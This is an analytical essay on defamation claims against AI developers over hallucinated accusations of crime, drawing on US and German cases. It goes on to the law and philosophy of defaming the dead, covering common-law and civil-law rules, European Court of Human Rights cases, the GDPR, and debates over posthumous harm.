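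A better-prepared plaintiff could, for example, support this element with expert testimony that other developers check accusations of crime against a source before showing them to a user, and that the defendant didn't. If precautions like the ones that removed unsupported details in Wang and Song's tests become common, a developer that skips them will look careless. But Eric Goldman's blog points to a weakness in any standard based on industry practice. A company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the practice a court then judges it by, and smaller developers may be unable to keep up.

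A defendant acts with actual malice if it knows that a statement is false or recklessly disregards whether it is. The term has little to do with spite. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Someone responsible for the statement must have been aware that it was probably false, so general carelessness isn't enough.

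This burden falls on more people than the term "public figure" suggests. Cason held that Walters, with his large radio audience, was a public figure at least on the subject of gun rights. A Georgia court decides whether someone is a public figure for a limited purpose by identifying the public controversy, then asking whether the plaintiff entered it voluntarily and whether the statement relates to the plaintiff's part in it. OpenAI cited a Georgia case in which a single media interview was enough. One reason for the rule is that public figures can respond publicly, and Walters did use his radio show to say that the accusation was false. That reason is weaker for AI-generated statements, because a person who doesn't know which users received a false answer can't reply to them, however large the person's own audience.

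OpenAI argued that it had not acted with malice because nobody at the company had written the text about Walters, reviewed it or known about it until he sued, so nobody could have been aware that it was false. It added that a public figure is highly unlikely ever to prove malice when a computer generated the statement. Cason agreed that Walters had not proved malice, and treated OpenAI's warnings and its work on reducing errors as evidence against recklessness.

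Volokh agrees that the relevant state of mind belongs to people at the company, not to the AI. But he argues in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that a company might well have acted with actual malice if it keeps publishing a statement after its executives and lawyers know it is false. On that view, a public figure's best evidence will usually be a notice telling the developer that a particular statement is false.

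### What a notice changes

Walters never told OpenAI about the error before he sued, whereas Starbuck told Google repeatedly. In December 2023 Starbuck posted publicly that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. By his account, she wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation. His lawyers sent letters that reached Google's legal department on or about 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs in the case.

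Google objected that Starbuck had not said what was in the letters, and that the letters had gone to lawyers rather than the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams rejected these objections, writing that it was possible that the letters had identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible, and that those people could have acted but did not. Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no binding authority that required him to.

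She also accepted a much stranger allegation, Starbuck's claim that the AI admitted to having been deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Claims Journal (2026) reports her comment that it would be premature to rule out that the AI can review and understand its own programming. She called the theory sensational and let it through only because nobody had yet gathered evidence. The theory deserves very little weight outside that setting, because someone who presses a chatbot for a confession may get one whether or not it is true.

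The opinion is narrow. In a footnote, Adams noted that Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output "can be defamatory", and she took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable in what she called murky waters. She did not decide what effect a warning has, because she had no evidence of which warnings users had seen. She also did not decide whose state of mind counts when a team builds and manages the AI. US law requires a plaintiff to trace actual malice to particular people in an organisation, and she found little case law on how to do that here.

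Keene's notices are more specific. He complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and says it apologised each time. Bot Mutiny reports that in his amended complaint of 14 October 2026, he alleges that an Overview in June 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence, another in July called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and a third in September called him a former "kingpin". He argues that this pattern over seventeen months shows actual malice, which he must prove because the court treats him as a limited public figure.

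Some of these statements are better evidence than others. Keene had told Google that he was not serving a life sentence and, by his account, Google had agreed, so if the same claim came back a year later, its staff can hardly say they didn't know it was false. The "kingpin" claim is weaker evidence, because Keene did plead guilty to a drug offence and nobody at Google would learn from a complaint about murder that "kingpin" was false. Google can also say that it tried to fix the summaries and failed, which is different from not caring. But it had at least one crude remedy, because it could stop generating summaries about Keene. Microsoft did something similar for the court reporter Martin Bernklau.

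### Harm

Walters's claim failed on this element too. Courts traditionally presume harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but Cason held that Walters had rebutted the presumption by admitting that he had suffered no harm. He could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia requires a plaintiff to ask for a correction first, and he never did.

Starbuck didn't need to show lost income. Google argued that Tennessee law applied because Starbuck lives there, and that Tennessee does not presume damages. Adams found that emotional distress would be enough even under Tennessee law, and that Starbuck had described his in detail, saying that he fears someone will attack him or his family over things he never did and that he has received death threats.

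Financial loss is easier to measure for a business. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google, alleging that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. It blames such answers for lost customers. No court has ruled on these issues in the case yet, because the parties first fought over which court should hear it. Reason's *Large Libel Models* reports that Google missed a key deadline and that a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts. Most private people will find harm harder to prove than a company with cancelled contracts. If an employer reads a false answer about an applicant and doesn't call, the applicant never learns why.

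### Whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services in the US broad immunity for what other people publish through them. *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (Nagel-Bennett, 2024) gives the example of a Google search that returns a link to a libellous blog post. The victim can sue the blogger but not Google. The immunity does not cover content that a company itself creates or helps to develop.

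In the cases about invented claims, there is no publisher other than the AI developer. If Wikipedia never mentioned a life sentence, as Keene says, and he can't sue Google over it, he can't sue anybody. This is a problem for the argument a developer can make that everything its model writes derives from other people's text, and that a search summary is just a longer version of the snippets Google has always shown under its links. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), by Volokh and Jane Bambauer, another law professor, discusses why Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

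The developer has a much stronger argument for Section 230 immunity when a model accurately repeats a false accusation from a newspaper. A person who repeats a libel is ordinarily as liable as its author, so Section 230 could decide such a case. Neither Walters nor Starbuck helps here, because OpenAI did not rely on the immunity at summary judgment and Google did not raise it in its motion to dismiss. The nearest ruling is in Bouck, a case about advertising. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative tools can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. That ruling was also on a motion to dismiss, and other courts don't have to follow it.

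In Germany, the Munich court that described AI Overviews as new and independent statements therefore treated them as Google's own. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this, noting that the linked sources did not support the Overviews' claims. ASIS International reports that the court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and held that the statements have no free-speech protection because they are the product of an algorithm and not a person's opinion. Google has said it will appeal, so the judgment is not final.

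Other German courts had already ruled on similar disputes in September 2025. The Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. The Frankfurt Regional Court refused a doctors' association an injunction over an AI Overview about a surgical procedure, because the court did not consider the text false when read as a whole.

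The contrast with Georgia comes partly from what the plaintiffs wanted. Walters asked for money, so he had to prove fault and harm. A German plaintiff who wants a court to stop a false statement need not prove fault, and such an order may be more useful than damages to someone like Keene, who mainly needs mentions of the life sentence to disappear. The courts also disagreed about free speech. OpenAI benefited from the actual malice rule, which is meant to protect people who speak about public affairs, but the Munich court did not think there was a speaker to protect.

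### Should developers be liable?

Developers say they can't check everything. OpenAI's expert testified that a model answers in nearly real time, so no human can review its output first, and that trying to would destroy much of its value. This is a good argument against requiring a developer to guarantee every sentence, but a poor one against narrower duties, such as requiring a source before a model says that a named person committed a crime, or acting on a complaint. Those duties also have drawbacks, because a filter that is too strict will hide true reports of crime, and people will send false complaints to get accurate reports removed.

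AEI (2025) defends the result in Walters because it encourages companies to warn users and to invest in reducing errors. It adds that a newspaper that printed a chatbot's false claim would be easier to sue than the chatbot's maker, and regards that difference as sound policy. But most false answers never appear in a newspaper, so their subjects have nobody else to sue. Warning users also costs companies far less than reducing errors.

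Warnings may also lose their effect as models improve. Reason quotes a passage arguing that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find a model reliable on familiar subjects start to trust it on others. A reader who has had many correct answers in a row will pay little attention to a warning in small print.

Volokh thinks companies offering language models are considerably more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms are. The Harvard law professor John Goldberg, in a review quoted in Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, largely agrees but finds the prospect of liability in some ways less grim. A wave of costly suits could push developers to refuse questions about people altogether, even when users have a good reason to ask. The fault requirement is the law's main protection against this,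 since a developer that takes reasonable care shouldn't lose, but it helps less if winning a suit still costs millions.

Liability after a specific notice seems easier to justify than liability for a first mistake, because the developer has to deal with only one known falsehood about one person, a far smaller task than preventing every possible one. But this approach leaves the first victim of each error without a remedy, and it depends on people finding out what a model writes about them.

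### Unsourced accusations of crime

A cautious writer would leave out any accusation of crime unless they have a source for it in front of them. Few statements do more damage, and courts have long presumed that such accusations cause harm. Readers also tend to take a statement like "he pleaded guilty to assault" literally. For a model, the source has to be a document it has retrieved in that conversation, because its memory of an obscure person's criminal record is especially likely to be wrong.

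A linked source must contain the claim made in the account and be about the same person. The writer should also not go beyond the stage that the case reached. For example, a writer can say that the SEC accused Grybniak of fraud, that a court found he had failed to register a token sale, and that he settled without admitting or denying the accusations. On Volokh's reading of the record, it would be wrong to say he was "found liable for fraud". If nobody made an accusation, adding "allegedly" or "some reports say" doesn't fix it, because those words falsely imply that someone did.

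If a user asks whether a named person has a conviction and the AI system finds no reliable report of one, it can say so. It should not go on to describe what someone with a similar name did, unless the user needs help telling the two people apart and the sources clearly distinguish them.

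## What the law protects after death

Suppose a model confuses D., the joiner, with his living namesake and describes D. as a convicted fraudster. D. could have sued over that while he was alive. Because he died in 2024, nobody can sue on his behalf in England, Australia or nearly all of the United States. In Germany or China, his daughter might have a claim.

### The common-law rule

England, Ireland, India, Australia and most of the United States share the common-law tradition. One of its old maxims is that a personal action, meaning a right to sue over a wrong to oneself, dies with the person. An estate therefore cannot sue over a false statement about someone who is already dead, and a defamation case already under way usually ends if the claimant dies. In a 2013 English case described by the Media Legal Defence Initiative, an organisation that defends journalists, the claimant died after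 the hearing but before the decision, and the judge ruled that there was no longer any legal basis for giving one.

An English judge defended the rule in 1887 by saying that the dead have no rights and can suffer no wrongs, which some philosophers dispute. He added that libel law protects living people from words that hold them up to hatred or ridicule, but not from every text that pains them. A Scottish judge in 1904 worried more about historians, because he reckoned that about half of history could count as defaming the dead. When the Scottish government considered changing the law in 2011, some people pointed out that the defamed person is usually the main witness, so a publisher would have to defend its story without being able to question them.

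The rule has also let newspapers print true stories they had been afraid to publish. According to the Media Legal Defence Initiative, the threat of a costly libel case kept British media from reporting that television presenter Jimmy Savile had abused children, and the story came out only after his death.

Articles about a dead person can harm the family. Tomlinson's *Case Law, Strasbourg, Putistin v Ukraine* describes the long campaign of Margaret and James Watson, whose 16-year-old daughter Diane was stabbed to death after a playground row at her Glasgow school. Their other child reportedly took his own life after reading an article that alleged Diane had been a bully. A Scottish consultation led to no change in the law. In June 2012, British MPs rejected an amendment that would have let close relatives sue over articles published up to 12 months after a death.

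The arguments for the rule are weaker when a model has made something up. A historian who accuses a dead general of cowardice has usually read something that supports the charge, and other historians can argue about it. If a model invents a fraud conviction for D., his daughter can get it corrected without harming historical inquiry. But a law that let her sue would also have let Savile's heirs sue, and the threat of a lawsuit can silence careful writers as easily as careless ones.

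A relative can still sue if the words also defame the relative. The Scottish courts give the example of a claim that a dead man's "children were bastards". So D.'s daughter might have a case if a model wrote that his whole family had knowingly lived off stolen money, but not if it called only him a thief. The date of publication can matter too. In Ireland, if the statement appeared while the person was alive, the estate can sue for financial loss but not for distress. An unusual Rhode Island law allows a claim over a defamatory obituary published within three months of the death.

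A few US states also make it a crime to libel the dead. Idaho and Nevada, for example, still define criminal libel to include malicious writing that tends to "blacken the memory" of a dead person, though prosecutions are very rare. India bars civil claims for defaming the dead, but its criminal law covers accusations that would have harmed the person's reputation in life and are meant to hurt their family.

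### Countries that protect the dead

Germany's best-known case concerned *Mephisto*, a novel Klaus Mann published in Amsterdam in 1936, three years after he left Germany. Its main character is an actor who betrays his political beliefs to make a career under the Nazis, and readers recognised him as Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor and director. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son and heir obtained an injunction against a West German edition.

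The publisher challenged the injunction in the Federal Constitutional Court (*BVerfGE 30, 173*, 1971). The court held that the right to develop one's personality freely ends at death, because only a living person can exercise it. But the state's duty to protect human dignity continues, and it can outweigh a novelist's artistic freedom. The judges split evenly on whether the lower courts had weighed the two correctly, so the injunction stood.

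The court added that the need for protection fades as the memory of the dead person does. It set no time limit. In 1989, 33 years after the painter Emil Nolde died, another German court protected him against forged pictures bearing his name. Nobody sued when *Mephisto* finally appeared in West Germany in 1981.

Germany also makes it a crime to disparage the memory of a dead person. Section 189 of its Criminal Code, reproduced in lexmea's *§ 189 StGB*, sets a penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine. According to MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*, a law firm's reference page, the writer must have acted intentionally. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from a relative, but they can sometimes act without one when the dead person was a victim of the Nazis or another tyranny.

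In Japan, defaming a dead person is a crime only if the statement is false. Japanese law is stricter about the living, since even a true statement can be criminal if publishing it serves no public interest. When relatives bring civil claims, Japanese courts have tended to ask whether the statement injured the relatives' own feelings of respect for the dead person.

Article 994 of China's Civil Code protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. The spouse, children and parents can sue, and if none are alive, other close relatives can. Separate laws protect "heroes and martyrs" and let prosecutors sue even if no family member does. A critical account of a revolutionary soldier can therefore carry a risk in China that it would in few other countries.

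| Law | Who may act | For how long | Is truth a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Nobody, unless the words also defame a living relative | No protection after death | Not relevant |
| Germany, civil | Close relatives, or someone the dead person chose | No fixed period; protection fades with memory | Usually |
| Germany, criminal | Close relatives, by complaint | No fixed period after death | Usually, unless the wording itself is insulting |
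| Japan, criminal | Relatives and descendants, by complaint | No fixed period after death, but within six months of learning who did it | Yes |
| China, civil | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives | As long as such relatives are alive | Generally for reputation, but not for privacy |

The criminal laws are poorly suited to generated text. If nobody at a developer knew that its model would write a falsehood about D., it is hard to show that anyone intended to disparage him. Intent is easier to show if the daughter reports the falsehood and the developer knowingly leaves it in place. Civil law is more useful to her, because a German court can order the developer to stop without proof of fault.

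### The dead person's interest or the family's?

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including some that follow the common-law rule and some that protect the dead. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, including reputation, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The court hears complaints only against states, so a relative can't sue a newspaper or an AI developer there. The relative can complain that national courts gave too little protection, and a publisher can complain that they restricted its freedom of expression too much.

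Mikhail Putistin played football for Dynamo Kyiv and took part in a famous match against a German team in occupied Kyiv in 1942. In 2001 the producer of a planned film about the match told a newspaper that the Germans had executed the four Dynamo players on the team, and that the others had worked in the police and collaborated with the Gestapo. State archives contained no evidence that Putistin had collaborated, and showed that he had been a prisoner in a concentration camp. His son asked the Ukrainian courts to order a correction, and they refused.

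In *Putistin v. Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted for the first time that damage to a dead relative's reputation can, "in certain circumstances", affect a living person's private life. But the son lost because the effect on him was remote. The article did not name his father, and the match poster printed with it was too small to read, so only a reader who already knew the line-up could have connected his father with the accusation. An account that names D. and calls him a fraudster would affect his daughter much more directly.

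A year later, in *Dzhugashvili v. Russia* (2014), the court rejected a complaint from Stalin's grandson. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta had called Stalin a "bloodthirsty cannibal" in an article about the shooting of Polish prisoners at Katyń in 1940, and the grandson had sued the paper and the writer for 10 million roubles. The court ruled that he could not rely on his grandfather's rights under Article 8, because they are not transferable. It also rejected the part of his complaint about his own private life. The judges said that people who take up leadership roles expose themselves to scrutiny, and they didn't want debates about history to move into courtrooms. They contrasted Stalin with Putistin, a private person caught up in historical events.

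Until *Genner v. Austria* (2016), it was fairly clear that the dead had no Article 8 rights that a relative could enforce, and that relatives could complain only about what had happened to the relatives themselves. In that case, Austria's interior minister had died suddenly on New Year's Eve 2006. The next day Michael Genner, who worked for a group supporting asylum seekers, published a statement calling her death "the good news for the New Year". He called her the minister "for torture and deportation" and used a word that compared her to Nazi officials. Her widower brought a private prosecution, and the Austrian courts fined Genner €1,200, half of it suspended.

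The Strasbourg judges found no violation of Genner's freedom of expression. They said the fine protected the reputation or rights of both the minister herself and her family. They also called an insult on the day after a death "an attack on the core of personality rights". If rights under Article 8 belong only to the living, it is unclear whose personality rights they meant. A commentary on the media-law blog Inforrm points out that the court said little about what the widower suffered and gave little weight to the apology Genner made to the family nine days after the death.

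The two decisions are partly compatible if a state is free to protect the dead, as Austria does, even though the Convention gives the dead no rights that would require every state to do so. The commentary on Inforrm considers this reading but argues that freedom of expression should then normally prevail, because it is a Convention right; but it did not prevail in *Genner*.

*MAC TV s.r.o. v. Slovakia* (2017) concerned a commentary on the politics of the Polish president Lech Kaczyński, which a Slovak channel broadcast two days after he died in a plane crash in 2010. It ended "I do not pity Poles. I envy them." The broadcasting regulator fined the channel €5,000 for offending the dead president's dignity. The court found that the fine violated freedom of expression. It read the last lines as a comment on Kaczyński's politics, not his death, and noted that the regulator had acted on its own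 initiative, without a request from his family. Because no relative was involved, the court had a chance to settle whether protecting a dead person's reputation is a legitimate reason to restrict speech at all. It declined to decide, although it had accepted that reason in *Genner* less than two years earlier.

The court also treated timing differently in these two cases. Genner made his statement the day after the death, and this counted heavily against him. In *MAC TV*, the Slovak government pointed out that the broadcast came two days after the crash, but the court gave this no weight because the Slovak authorities had not relied on it in their decisions. It is therefore hard to draw a general rule from these cases about how long people must hold back criticism after a death.

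The confusion continued in a later case, *M.L. v. Slovakia* (2021). A Slovak priest with two spent convictions for sexual offences died in 2006. Two years later, three tabloids published articles with his full name, details of his sex life and a claim that he had killed himself. His mother said he had died of drug intoxication and medical negligence. The Slovak courts rejected her lawsuit, even though the journalists could not explain where much of their information had come from. The Strasbourg court found that the Slovak courts had failed to protect the mother's private life and awarded her €5,000.

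Following *Putistin*, the judges treated the son's reputation as "part and parcel" of the mother's private life. But they also wrote that his crimes could not "deprive him entirely of the protection of Article 8", which suggests he still had that protection. In *ECtHR judgment may have significant consequences for domestic libel and privacy law*, the London barristers' chambers 5RB takes the judgment as a sign that harm to a dead person's reputation may be actionable, at least through the rights of the living.

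The family's interest explains the outcomes better than the dead person's does, although *Genner* doesn't fit this pattern. The mother won after showing a serious effect on her own life, and Putistin's son lost because the effect on him was slight. If the interest belongs to the family, a man without close relatives loses all protection when he dies, and a daughter can effectively end a dispute over a false account by not objecting to it. If it belongs to the dead person, a regulator might act for someone with no family, but governments could also use that power to guard the reputations of dead leaders. In a second commentary on Inforrm, a lawyer whose organisation intervened in *MAC TV* quotes the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law. The Commission doubts that an interest in reputation after death is important enough to count as a human right.

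### Data about the dead

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected and sometimes have data erased. The regulation does not apply to the dead, according to recital 27, one of its introductory explanatory notes, but member states may make their own rules. D.'s daughter therefore can't use the GDPR on his behalf to correct an account that calls him a fraudster.

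Some countries have their own rules for dead people's data. Denmark applies its data protection rules for ten years after a death. Spain lets relatives and heirs ask for access, correction or deletion, unless the dead person forbade it. In Italy, someone can exercise a dead person's data rights if they have an interest of their own or a family reason that deserves protection. France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data.

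The GDPR can still apply to an account of a dead person if the account contains information about somebody living. If a model writes that D. had a hereditary disease, it reveals something about his daughter's health risks. If it attaches the living namesake's fraud conviction to D.'s life story, the conviction is still data about the namesake. A developer can't avoid the regulation by labelling a whole account as about a dead person, especially since models sometimes get that label wrong.

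### Publicity rights and digital replicas

Many US states give a person's heirs control over some commercial uses of the person's name, image or voice. California's right lasts for 70 years after death and New York's for 40. These laws mainly target advertising and merchandise and generally leave room for news, biography and history. A company that sold subscriptions to a chatbot under a dead singer's name might need the heirs' permission, but a short account of the singer's life written at a user's request is much closer to a biography.

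Newer laws on digital replicas are narrower still. A 2024 California law covers realistic computer-generated imitations of a dead person's voice or appearance in films, videos and sound recordings, but not text alone. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video generator Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. A false written account of King would not have raised the same issues of image or voice.

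### One model in many countries

A developer could follow the strictest law everywhere, but users in London would get accounts of Chinese soldiers written to satisfy Chinese prosecutors, and historians would lose much of what they need. If it followed the most permissive law, its model could falsely accuse any dead person of crimes, and the developer would risk lawsuits in China and orders in Germany to stop making such claims. Varying the answers by country helps only partly, because people copy text across borders and D.'s daughter may not live where the user does.

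In most places that protect the dead, an invented accusation against a named private person is risky, while a sourced account of a political leader's public acts is usually safe. *M.L.* adds that even when a private person's crime is a matter of public interest, a writer should keep to what public court files support and leave out lurid details of the person's private life.

These laws do not settle most decisions about a short biography, such as whether D.'s 1989 fine for theft should take up one of the five sentences in an account of his life. The GDPR does not protect his data, and because the fine was real, his daughter would have little chance of a defamation claim over it, even in Germany.

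## Whether the dead can be wronged by what is said of them

The European Court of Human Rights left it unclear in *Genner* whether the insult had wronged the dead minister herself or only her family. Philosophers disagree about this question. If an account falsely calls D. a fraudster, some would say that it wrongs D. himself, and others that it can wrong only living people, such as his daughter.

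The debate depends on a distinction between harming and wronging. An event harms someone if it makes their life go worse for them, but an act can wrong someone without harming them, as ChatGPT's false accusation arguably wronged Mark Walters. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017), a philosopher's blog post, gives the example of a man whose wife cheats on him without his ever finding out, and holds that she wrongs him but doesn't harm him. People who think she also harms him will find it easier to believe that slander can harm the dead.

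### The argument that nothing can harm the dead

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies. While we exist, death has not come, and once it has come, we no longer exist. The same reasoning applies to anything people say about us afterwards. Luper (2012), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, sets out a modern version in seven steps, which come down to four premises and a conclusion:

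1. If an event harms someone, it harms them at some particular time.
2. Nothing can harm a person at a time when that person does not exist.
3. A person stops existing at death.
4. An event can't harm anyone before it happens, because causes don't work backwards.
5. Therefore, nothing that happens after a person's death can harm them.

The argument assumes that there is no afterlife, since the dead might learn of a slander there and suffer from it as the living do.

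In *Posthumous Harm*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Heathwood (2025) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends are polite to his face but betray and ridicule him behind his back. Many people think this is bad for the man even if he never feels any effect. If they are right, being unable to hear slander is not enough to protect the dead from it. But D. no longer exists, unlike Nagel's man at the time his friends ridicule him. Heathwood calls this the Problem of the Missing Subject.

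### The ante-mortem person

In 1984 the philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg each argued that slandering someone after their death harms the ante-mortem person, meaning the person as they were while alive. Pitcher held that an event harms someone when it goes against one of their more important desires or interests, and that people have desires about what will happen after they die.

Geoffrey Scarre defends this answer in *Speaking of the Dead*. He imagines a Professor Jones, who wants above all to be known as an honest scientist. After Jones dies, a jealous colleague falsely accuses him of cheating, and people believe it. Jones therefore unknowingly spent his career on a project that was going to fail. The victim is the living professor, who did exist. Feinberg dates the harm from when a person first acquires the interest in question. He had earlier suggested that interests outlive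 their owners and are themselves harmed, but he gave that up because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

Pitcher argues that the lie makes something true of the past without causing any change in it, so it doesn't have to act backward in time. If the world had ended under the president after Ronald Reagan, Reagan would have been the second-to-last president throughout his term, though nobody could have known it. Heathwood describes a woman who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another five years later, she makes the announcement false without changing the earlier cigarette. In the same way, a lie told about D. now could make it true that his hope of leaving an honest name was going to fail.

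The blog post objects that this makes the future inevitable, because if it is already true that Jones will lose his good name, nobody can prevent it. Ott's *Are There Duties To The Dead?* (2012) also argues that the view requires determinism. But the fact that the colleague will lie doesn't mean that he has to. And a philosopher who thinks claims about the future are not yet true or false can say that Jones's hope fails only when the colleague speaks. Heathwood allows that this position may have serious problems, but backward causation isn't one of them.

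### Objections and defences

Ernest Partridge made the best-known objection in 1981. "Nothing happens to the dead", he wrote, and an interest exists only as long as somebody has a stake in it. After Jones dies, nobody has the stake in his reputation that Jones had. Partridge argued that even a living person is not harmed by a libel that circulates far away and never affects them. He thought we resist this conclusion because we can't quite believe that the lie will never reach the victim. His position is consistent, but it implies that Nagel's man has suffered no misfortune.

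Joan Callahan argued that if the harm happened while the victim was alive, as the ante-mortem view holds, then the person who causes it seems to be to blame years before doing anything. Heathwood reports Raymond Belliotti's reply that blame can start with the act even if the harm dates from earlier, which seems enough to answer her.

James Stacey Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier statements true or false, but he doubts that they can make an earlier life go worse. The second cigarette changed how we describe the first, but it harmed nobody. Heathwood answers that if it is bad for a person to have a desire that will go unfulfilled, nothing more is needed for the harm to follow. The logic is sound, but Taylor can reject the assumption because he thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for us. The argument about time therefore depends on whether something can harm a person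 who never feels it.

Even people who accept unfelt harms have to explain why D.'s old wishes should count now that he no longer wants anything. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to go when he turns fifty, staying at home doesn't harm him. One answer is that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas nobody makes their hope for a good name after death depend on still having that hope when they are dead. But even if the boy had insisted on going whatever he wanted by then, missing the ride would hardly seem bad for him. Another answer is that the boy changed his mind and the dead did not. But Heathwood points out that we would also ignore the wish if the son had lost it through a blow to the head. He considers this kind of problem more serious than backward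 causation, and he does not decide whether posthumous harm is real.

*Posthumous Repugnancy* (Kultgen 2022) raises a newer objection. Kultgen imagines Rosa, who dies contented at 100. Her only wish about the future, a weak one, is that anyone who speaks of her will say only good things. Her neighbours then start a cult that speaks ill of her every day for thousands of years. If each insult harms her slightly, the total harm will eventually outweigh her hundred happy years, and her life will turn out not to have been worth living. Kultgen finds this absurd and concludes that posthumous harm is impossible. Someone who believes in posthumous harm could reply that going against one weak wish can do only limited harm, however often people do it. Kultgen rejects that reply, but it seems more plausible to me than the claim that a cult can ruin a life that has already gone well.

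In *Welfare and Harm After Death* (2013), Barbara Baum Levenbook defends posthumous harm without appealing to what the dead person wanted. As Heathwood describes it, her argument starts with a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. The abuse degrades her, and that is bad for her whatever she feels. Levenbook argues that abusing a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is in the same way. Her account could protect someone who never thought about their reputation after death, but she deliberately avoids the question of when the harm occurs. That leaves the Epicurean argument partly unanswered, whereas the ante-mortem view can at least date the harm to when the person had the relevant desire.

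In *The vulnerability of the dead*, Scarre tests the ante-mortem view on two lives. The first is that of King Priam of Troy, who saw the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. Scarre thinks Priam's life would still have been tragic if he had died happy while the Greek fleet was at sea. The second is that of a painter modelled on Van Gogh, who dies poor and miserable and then becomes famous. Scarre admits that the fame hardly seems to have made the painter's life better. He thinks the cases differ because the collapse of everything Priam had built stands out in one, and the painter's daily unhappiness stands out in the other. The examples are unlikely to change anyone's mind, because people who judge a life mainly by how it feels to the person living it will find the painter's case more convincing.

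### Herzog and the grieving relatives

Don Herzog's book *Defaming the Dead* (2017) argues that a dead person's estate should be able to sue for defamation. Unlike Pitcher, Herzog holds that the harm happens after death, when the slander appears. He argues against what he calls the oblivion thesis, the claim that nothing after our death can affect us. *Gossip and Gore* (Williams 2018), a review of the book, distinguishes two of his arguments against this thesis. First, law and custom often treat the dead as having claims on us, for example when courts enforce a will. Second, a daughter would be horrified by an obituary that falsely called her father a sadistic paedophile, and Herzog argues that the simplest explanation is that she thinks it harms her father.

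Williams replies that insults to our relatives upset us even when they do the relatives no harm. If a guest at a party told you your husband was worthless, you would be angry even if your husband never heard about it. People's sense of themselves is bound up with those they love, and many bereaved people half feel that the dead are still there. This is a good answer to the argument from grief, because it explains the daughter's horror without assuming that anyone has harmed her father. Williams finds the example of wills more persuasive and agrees that we respect them partly because we think we owe it to the dead. But he doubts that this is enough to justify a new right to sue, and he asks how money could compensate a dead person.

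### Reasons that don't require harm to the dead

Whatever the cause of the daughter's distress, it is a reason not to slander her father. Scarre accepts this but points out that the reason concerns what we owe the daughter, so it doesn't protect people who died so long ago that nobody minds what is said about them.

A concern for truthful remembrance also covers people who died long ago. In Scarre's reading of Immanuel Kant, giving people the praise and blame they deserve matters for its own sake, and anyone, even a stranger, may defend a dead person against slander. The Richard III Society, which has several thousand members, has defended an English king who died in 1485 since its founding in 1924. A person can value such accuracy and still deny that the dead have claims. Kant thought that slander also wrongs the dead person, though he admitted he couldn't explain how that was possible.

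Partridge appealed to the interests of people alive now. Alfred Nobel could plan his prizes because he expected later generations to respect his will. If people ignored the wishes of the dead whenever it suited them, nobody could make such plans with confidence, and the living would lose something they value. The same reasoning applies to reputations, though less strongly. Scarre doubts that many people care what strangers will think of them centuries from now, and a breach that nobody discovers weakens nobody's confidence.

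On any of these accounts, slandering D. can be wrong even if D. is not wronged. Taylor calls such an act "wrongdoing that refers to the dead".

### A lie, a secret and a harsh judgment

Suppose that one account of D. falsely says he committed fraud. Another reveals that he could never read, which is true and which he hid all his life. A third says, on good evidence, that he drank and neglected his daughter. The views lead to different verdicts:

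| View | False claim of fraud | True secret | Harsh but true judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later events can set back D.'s interests (Pitcher, Feinberg, Herzog) | Harms him if he cared about his name | Harms him if he wanted it kept | May harm him, but can still be justified |
| Degradation is bad for D. whatever he wanted (Levenbook) | Harms him if it degrades him | Harms him only if the exposure is degrading | Fair criticism need not degrade him |
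| We have no duties to the dead (Ott) | Does not wrong him | Does not wrong him | Does not wrong him |
| We owe consideration to survivors | Wrong if it hurts his daughter | Depends largely on her wishes | May hurt her, or be what she wants said |
| Truthful remembrance matters | Wrong | Allowed if it helps people understand him | Allowed, and sometimes needed |
| The living want fair treatment later | Wrong | Wrong if people would stop confiding in each other | Allowed |

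Even someone who agrees with Ott can object to the lie, because it misleads readers and may hurt the daughter. When a model invents the fraud, there may be no malicious author. That makes no difference on Pitcher's view, because a false account defeats D.'s hope for his name if people believe it.

The views differ most over the secret. Scarre notes that many people regard their medical history or sexual tastes as nobody else's business, and that there is usually less need to know someone's faults once that person can do no more harm. He makes an exception when silence would leave an innocent person with the blame. Suppose D.'s daughter is happy to talk about his illiteracy. If the only duty is to her, her consent is enough, but if D. as he was when alive has a claim, his wish still counts against publishing. Protecting the dead can also hinder historians. *Legal Cases on Posthumous Reputation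 and Posthumous Privacy* (2014) argues that laws protecting the reputation and privacy of the dead can provide a legal justification for censoring history.

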